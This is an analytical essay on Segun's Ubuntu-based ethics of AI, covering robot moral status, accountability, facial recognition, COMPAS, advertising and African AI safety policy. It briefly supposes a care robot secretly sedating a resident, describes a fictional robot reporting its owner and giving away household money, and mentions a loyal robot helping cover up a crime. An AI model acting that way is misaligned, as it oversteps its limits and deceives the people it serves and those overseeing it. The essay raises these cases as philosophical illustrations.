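Segun thinks some machines could be moral patients. People can show solidarity with a care robot or a robot nanny, so these could enter the moral circle as objects of communal relationships, alongside pets and trees. He says questions about consciousness and rationality don't apply here. He doubts that autonomous weapons or self-driving cars would qualify, because people are unlikely to relate to them in this way. Later in the paper, though, he says AI's sentience and capacity to commune are not yet as robust as a human's, and concludes that an AI system can't properly recognise that capacity in people.

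These claims are compatible if he means that a care robot can receive solidarity but can't yet give it. A tree is in the same position. His wording makes this harder to see, because he ends the passage on care robots by saying that the test is whether AI systems can be "subjects of a relationship", and by his own account they can't yet do this well.

A more serious problem is how a machine qualifies for the circle. Segun refers to an entity that deserves solidarity, and soon afterwards to systems towards which people actually show it. If actual affection is enough, he has no good reason to exclude weapons. American soldiers in Iraq gave medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them, and they could presumably grow just as fond of an armed robot. If the machine must deserve solidarity, he has to explain what makes a care robot deserving without appealing to consciousness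 or rationality, which he has already set aside.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar view from feminist and posthumanist philosophy, without relying on African ethics. It bases moral consideration on relationships rather than a machine's verified inner properties, and proposes asking which obligations an interaction creates. This may help Segun, because those obligations need not be to the machine. For example, if a care home scrapped a robot that an old woman had come to love, the home might wrong her but not the robot.

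### Could a machine be a person?

Metz reserves full moral status for beings that can be both subjects and objects of communal relationships. His arguments against utilitarian machines don't depend on any machine meeting this standard, because they concern what designers should program. That question arises even if machines are only tools.

Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, argues that an AI could meet Metz's standard. Wareham argues that people should accept an AI as a person if it consistently behaved like a subject and they could identify with it, but doesn't claim that such an AI will ever exist. People already identify with fictional robots, and some treat real ones as companions.

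Wareham has two replies to the objection that the machine might only be simulating sympathy. First, wrongly denying a being moral status is worse than wrongly granting it. For example, treating slaves as less than persons was a far graver error than the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. Second, faking would be impossible in practice, because to pass as human in conversation, an unthinking device would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe.

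The second reply now looks weak. The calculation suits a device that stores a ready-made response to every possible conversation. Language models compute their responses and need far less storage, so their fluent sympathy doesn't prove that they feel anything. The first reply still has force, but mistaken generosity toward robots can harm people when their interests compete. If the care-home robot were a person, for instance, the designer would have to count harm to it in the total.

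In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Jecker, Atuire and Martin Ajei focus less on a machine's inner life. They compare two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl and becomes part of her family's life. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is conscious and brilliant at moral reasoning. He reports one of his owners, Miranda, for lying in court to convict the man who raped her friend. He also gives the money he has earned for the household to charity. Miranda goes to prison, and the couple may no longer be able to adopt a boy as they had planned.

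Jecker and Atuire conclude that by Ubuntu standards Klara is a person and Adam is not, because personhood depends on communing with people and showing virtues such as loyalty and generosity. Kantians and utilitarians would accept Adam but might be unsure about Klara. The relational standard carries a danger, because it counts Adam's honesty against him partly for hurting the people closest to him. A household robot modeled on Klara might help its family cover up a crime unless it could tell when loyalty should give way.

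Their view also limits a robot's moral standing. They imagine an improved Klara who relates to people better than any human can, but they hold that one should still save a human before her if other things are equal. Their reason is that people judge from a human standpoint. But if standing depends on how well a being relates to humans, it is hard to see why a human should always take priority over a robot that relates to them better. In 2022, they thought existing robots were nothing like Klara.

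### Who answers for the robot?

Being a moral patient would not make a robot a moral agent. People can love a care robot that never makes a moral decision, and the claim that AI communes, though less robustly than humans do, doesn't show that it makes moral decisions either.

Part of the disagreement over artificial agents is about what "agent" means. Segun describes a modest standard from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, under which an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and adapts its rules through experience. A care robot that learned from its residents could meet this standard. It could also be an artificial moral agent in the broad sense, since its makers would have designed it to act as if it decided on moral grounds.

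Moore's argument supports the possibility of machines that apply moral principles, provided that someone can make the principles precise enough. Such machines would be only explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. Moore seems to claim much more when she concludes that fully moral machines are the future, but she doesn't show that a machine could have the consciousness or free will of a full ethical agent.

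Segun suggests that accountability may be the main thing artificial agents lack. If the care-home robot secretly sedated the shouting man, his family could have it switched off or reprogrammed. But they would demand an explanation and an apology from the people who ran the home and from the company that decided how much his dignity should count.

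## How does he judge AI systems in use, and does the judgement hold up?

In the 2024 paper, Segun applies his ethics to AI systems that companies, police forces and courts already use, and he finds fault with nearly all of them. He argues that they threaten communal relationships and human dignity, mainly because businesses adopt AI to make money. Many of his complaints are fair, but most don't depend on a relational ethics, and he has little evidence that AI is weakening communal life.

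### What a system adds and what it lacks

Segun describes two kinds of problem. Negative added values are harms a system causes because its developers focused on a business goal and ignored ethics. Absent values are local needs and circumstances the developers left out.

Recruitment software is one of his examples of negative added values. Employers use it to sort thousands of applications by keywords, and it can reject qualified people who lack an elite degree or a well-known former employer. If it has learned from biased hiring records, it may also reject people with ethnic-sounding names. Segun objects that such screening reduces applicants to data and holds back both them and their communities.

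His main example of absent values comes from Nigeria. In October 2020, protesters posted photos and videos of police abuses on Facebook, whose software flagged images as false and deleted them. Facebook had developed its algorithms to fight disinformation after the 2016 American election. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues report the opposite failure in Ethiopia, where the company's moderation missed hate speech and violent content during the Tigray war.

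"Absent values" is a misleading name for the Nigerian problem. Facebook and the protesters both wanted people to see the truth, but the software lacked information about what was happening in Nigeria. An instruction to respect communal relationships would not have helped, but Nigerian moderators might have recognised a genuine photo. The two categories also overlap, since recruitment software that undervalues a good Nigerian university lacks local information too. The categories still give developers two useful things to check before releasing a product abroad.

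### Facial recognition

Segun's argument about facial recognition has four steps:

1. People have dignity because they can commune with others, so everyone should treat them as having worth in themselves.
2. Facial recognition turns a face into measurements, such as the spacing of the eyes, and compares them with a database.
3. If the police jail someone because of a false match, they cut that person off from family and friends.
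4. So anyone using the technology responsibly must treat people as more than the sum of their facial features.

Measuring a face is not disrespectful in itself, since opticians do it every day. The third step matters more because it concerns a harm to relationships. But prison also separates guilty people from their families, so the objection depends on the prisoner's innocence, which is important in every major moral theory.

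Segun supports the argument by citing an error rate of over 30% for people with darker skin, especially women. In the 2025 agenda, Segun and colleagues give the exact error rates from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru: 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That study tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. It didn't measure how often a system mistakes one person for another, and its figures are eight years old. Segun says that accuracy has since improved. To judge a police system today, one would need that system's rate of false matches for each group.

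Even a low false-match rate can produce many mistakes. Campaigners said police in South Wales might have scanned 500,000 people without consent. Suppose 100 of those people were wanted and the system spotted them all, but it also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others. It would produce about 500 false matches, so about five out of every six alerts would point to the wrong person.

Segun adds that collecting people's facial data without consent fails to respect them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, without relying on the capacity to commune, that the Welsh police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law.

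### COMPAS and the possibility of forgiveness

COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Because Segun thinks AI can't properly recognise people's capacity to commune, he argues that COMPAS can't tell whether a defendant is able to relate well to others. He concludes that courts should not use it for judgments or for assessing the risk of reoffending.

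But COMPAS predicts behaviour, and a tool might do that well without detecting the capacity to commune or understanding relationships. A judge also doesn't need to find out whether a defendant has dignity, since nearly every adult has it under Metz's theory. Segun comes close to denying this when he equates dignity with a capacity to relate *positively* to others, because a hostile defendant might then have less of it.

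Segun has a better argument based on forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution. A man who committed a robbery at nineteen may since have repaid his victim and made peace with her. A risk score based on his record counts the robbery but may miss the reconciliation. Developers could add reconciliation to the data, but the tool would count it only if it lowered the predicted risk. On a relational view, reconciliation matters even if the risk stays the same. This argument applies equally to a human judge who looks only at the criminal record.

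Segun also cites the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants. This kind of gap is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups, and 60% of those it rates "high risk" in each group go on to reoffend.

- **Group A:** the tool rates 50 people high risk, and 30 of them reoffend. Another 10 reoffend despite a low rating. Of the 60 who never reoffend, 20 had a high rating, or 33%.
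- **Group B:** the tool rates 20 people high risk, and 12 of them reoffend. Another 8 reoffend despite a low rating. Of the 80 who never reoffend, 8 had a high rating, or 10%.

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who do not reoffend are over three times as likely to get one. The gap arises because more people in group A reoffend, according to the records. If that is because the police watch them more closely, part of the injustice began before anyone built the tool, but a court that relies on the rating still passes it on.

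### Targeted advertising

Companies track what people do on their phones, watches and computers, then use the data to target advertisements. They also recommend content that keeps people online for longer. Segun argues that this treats people merely as a means to a sale or an election victory, and does nothing for their capacity to commune or their vitality. He concludes that it undermines their dignity.

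The complaint about using people merely as a means comes from Kant. The relational part of the argument is weaker, because failing to improve someone's capacity to commune is different from damaging it. A hardware shop, for example, does not improve that capacity but does not damage it. Segun would need to show that advertising takes people away from one another or makes them worse at relating.

*Beyond a buzzword*, an essay by Anye Nyamnjoh that the University of Cape Town republished in 2025, describes a more distinctive objection from relational thinkers. They criticise the usual reliance on individual consent because one person's data often reveals things about other people. For example, a woman who uploads her phone's address book gives a company information about everyone in it. These thinkers want communities to share responsibility for data. Segun relies on individual informed consent,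 although collective control would fit his ethics well.

### Which verdicts need the relational view?

Kantians and utilitarians could share most of Segun's verdicts, though for different reasons.

| System | Utilitarian objection | Kantian objection | What the relational view adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software | Employers miss good workers, and rejected applicants suffer | Applicants lose out for reasons unrelated to merit | The applicant's community loses too |
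| Facebook's moderation in Nigeria | Police abuses may continue | Facebook silences people who are telling the truth | Protesters lose a way of acting together |
| Facial recognition | False arrests cause suffering | The police scan people without consent | A false arrest separates someone from family and friends |
| COMPAS | Mistaken scores do harm | Courts judge a person by other people's behaviour | Reconciliation matters even when it doesn't change the risk |
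| Targeted advertising | People become addicted or waste money | Companies manipulate people for profit | Time online may replace time with others |

The relational view differs most clearly from utilitarian and Kantian ethics when a system works well and people have agreed to use it. Naidoo describes a possible "relational apartheid", in which companies and health services use chatbots for customer service and mental health support, and poorer people may increasingly deal with machines while richer people still talk to human beings. A utilitarian might welcome the chatbots if they made poor users feel better, and a Kantian might accept them if users knew what they were talking to. A relational ethicist could still object that poor people were losing relationships in which someone recognises them in return, though this objection is weaker if they would otherwise get no help at all.

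### Does AI weaken communal life?

Segun's broadest claim is that social media recommendations spread Western individualism among young Africans and isolate them from others. He cites a mental health institute at the University of Utah, which reports that depression is three times as common among young adults on social media. Social media may cause depression, but depressed people may also spend more time online, or loneliness may cause both. The comparison also covers all social media use, so it can't isolate the effect of AI recommendations. And depression doesn't measure communal values, since someone who is depressed may still care deeply about their family.

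His other evidence has similar gaps. He cites a Pew survey showing that Africans under 30 are more likely to go online than those aged 50 or over, and infers that young Africans are constantly exposed to non-African values. But they might be using the internet to watch Nigerian films or message their grandparents. He also claims that designers have made digital spaces addictive, and cites a study of brain abnormalities in teenagers with internet addiction, but that study can't show what designers did.

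Researchers could get better evidence by following similar towns that received a recommendation system at different times. They could measure how often people visited relatives, helped neighbours or joined local groups before and after it arrived. If these activities fell only in the towns that had the system, Segun's claim would be much stronger.

Some loosening of communal ties might be good. Nyamnjoh's essay discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue from African feminist ethics that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalised. A woman who learns online that she may leave a violent husband has become more individualistic in one sense, but on Metz's view she has also escaped someone who was degrading her capacity to commune.

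### Is the problem AI or profit?

Segun says that businesses adopt AI to cut costs and raise revenue, and treat ethics as an afterthought. He adds that technology companies in Africa follow a pattern similar to colonialism, which other scholars have called digital colonialism. The companies present themselves as the answer to the continent's problems while taking data without informed consent and paying poor wages, for example to Kenyans who label images for self-driving cars. One of those scholars, Abeba Birhane, points out that technology companies use algorithms where colonial powers used brute force.

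Low pay for labelling images is a serious complaint, but it isn't specific to AI, since the same company could underpay people in a call centre. Segun counts it against AI partly because his definition of AI follows the writer Dan McQuillan, who holds that one can't separate AI's calculations from the institutions that use them. On that definition, almost anything a technology company does wrong can count as a fault of AI.

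Profit doesn't explain all his cases either. Police forces and courts don't use facial recognition or COMPAS to sell anything. Segun and colleagues report fears that governments in Zimbabwe and Uganda will use facial recognition against their opponents. Ugandan police said the technology had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A ban on data sales would do little to prevent such uses.

Segun recommends putting human well-being before corporate greed, but he doesn't separate his concern about profit from his claim that machines can't properly recognise the capacity to commune. That claim would apply equally to a charity's software. If it is right, some decisions should stay with people whoever owns the machine. If profit is the main problem, the remedies are better labour law, privacy law and perhaps public ownership.

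### Can AI support dignity?

Maiyane (2024) also bases dignity on the capacity for communal relationships, but reaches a more balanced conclusion. His University of Pretoria thesis, *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective*, which Metz co-supervised, applies this idea to healthcare and warfare. He finds clear cases in which AI would undermine dignity and clear cases in which it would enhance it.

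Segun's own examples support this. He mentions that facial recognition can help find missing people but never weighs this benefit. A correct match might return a lost child to her parents, a large gain for their relationships. The 2025 agenda also lists African projects that use AI to support survivors of gender-based violence, including HerSafeSpace in Nigeria and Zuzi in South Africa.

These benefits count against treating all commercial AI as hostile to African ethics. They don't refute Segun, who asks only whether certain values are at risk from AI as people use it today. Maiyane asks how each use affects people's capacity for relationships, and Segun could adopt this approach without changing his moral theory.

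### Is Ubuntu just a token?

In *Beyond a buzzword*, Nyamnjoh complains that papers on AI and Ubuntu often describe a problem such as bias or privacy, introduce Ubuntu as an alternative to individualism, and praise its commitment to care and solidarity. He says these papers don't show how Ubuntu would change anyone's analysis or decisions. In the announcement of a talk that October, he warned of tokenism. He doesn't name Segun in either text, and he notes exceptions such as the work on consent and on feminist ethics.

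The criticism fits some parts of Segun's paper better than others. His definition of harm goes well beyond praising solidarity, and his remarks on reconciliation would change what a court considers. But when he discusses recruitment software and advertising, he mostly uses African values to restate objections that other people already make. He is candid about leaving the practical method to future research, but doing so concedes much of Nyamnjoh's point.

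Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, makes the harsher criticism that Ubuntu is too generic for a developer to use in deciding what to build. Yilma examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found ideas resembling Ubuntu only in Benin's, which doesn't name Ubuntu or explain how to apply it. This suggests that African policymakers were not looking to philosophers for an Ubuntu code for machines. It doesn't show that the ethics is mistaken, since governments often overlook good ideas.

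### Segun's turn to AI safety

Segun's recent work on policy relies much less on African ethics. He led the 25 authors of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025. Segun and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse of AI, technical failures and wider social harms such as job losses. Of 41 African countries in one index, they found that only 11, or 26.8%, showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose:

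- a policy approach based on human rights
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system for threats such as deepfakes, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

In November 2025, AI4D announced a new research lab at the University of Cape Town, run in partnership with Segun's employer (*Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). However, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) find in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety.

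At a University of Cape Town discussion in June 2025, Segun distinguished AI safety, which concerns whether a system works reliably and avoids unintended harm, from AI ethics, which concerns whether systems and societies are just. He also warned against copying the European Union's AI Act without adapting it, and said that unenforced laws only appear to protect people. Another participant, Jantina De Vries, asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it becomes part of safety. People might then treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. Her question is difficult for Segun because, under his relational ethics, people should care for one another as well as avoid harm.

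That September, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) quoted Segun as saying that Africa's perspective had been "vitally missing" from the debate. He thought this was probably because developers don't necessarily build models with Africa in mind. This is the idea behind absent values, but it concerns African conditions and participation more than African moral theory. The 2025 agenda is based on human rights and cites his 2024 paper only once, in support of aligning AI with the values and needs of African communities. It doesn't appeal to Ubuntu or the capacity to commune. But the agenda has 25 authors, so it is a poor guide to Segun's own philosophy, and he may simply have chosen language that governments already accept.

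The change of language affects the argument. Segun and colleagues advise against using AI for tasks such as predictive policing and credit scoring, even with good local data, because AI is bad at such social predictions. Segun had earlier reached a similar verdict on COMPAS by appealing to dignity and reconciliation. A government can accept the newer reason without taking a view on African ethics, but that reason would no longer hold if the predictions became reliable, while the argument from reconciliation would still apply.
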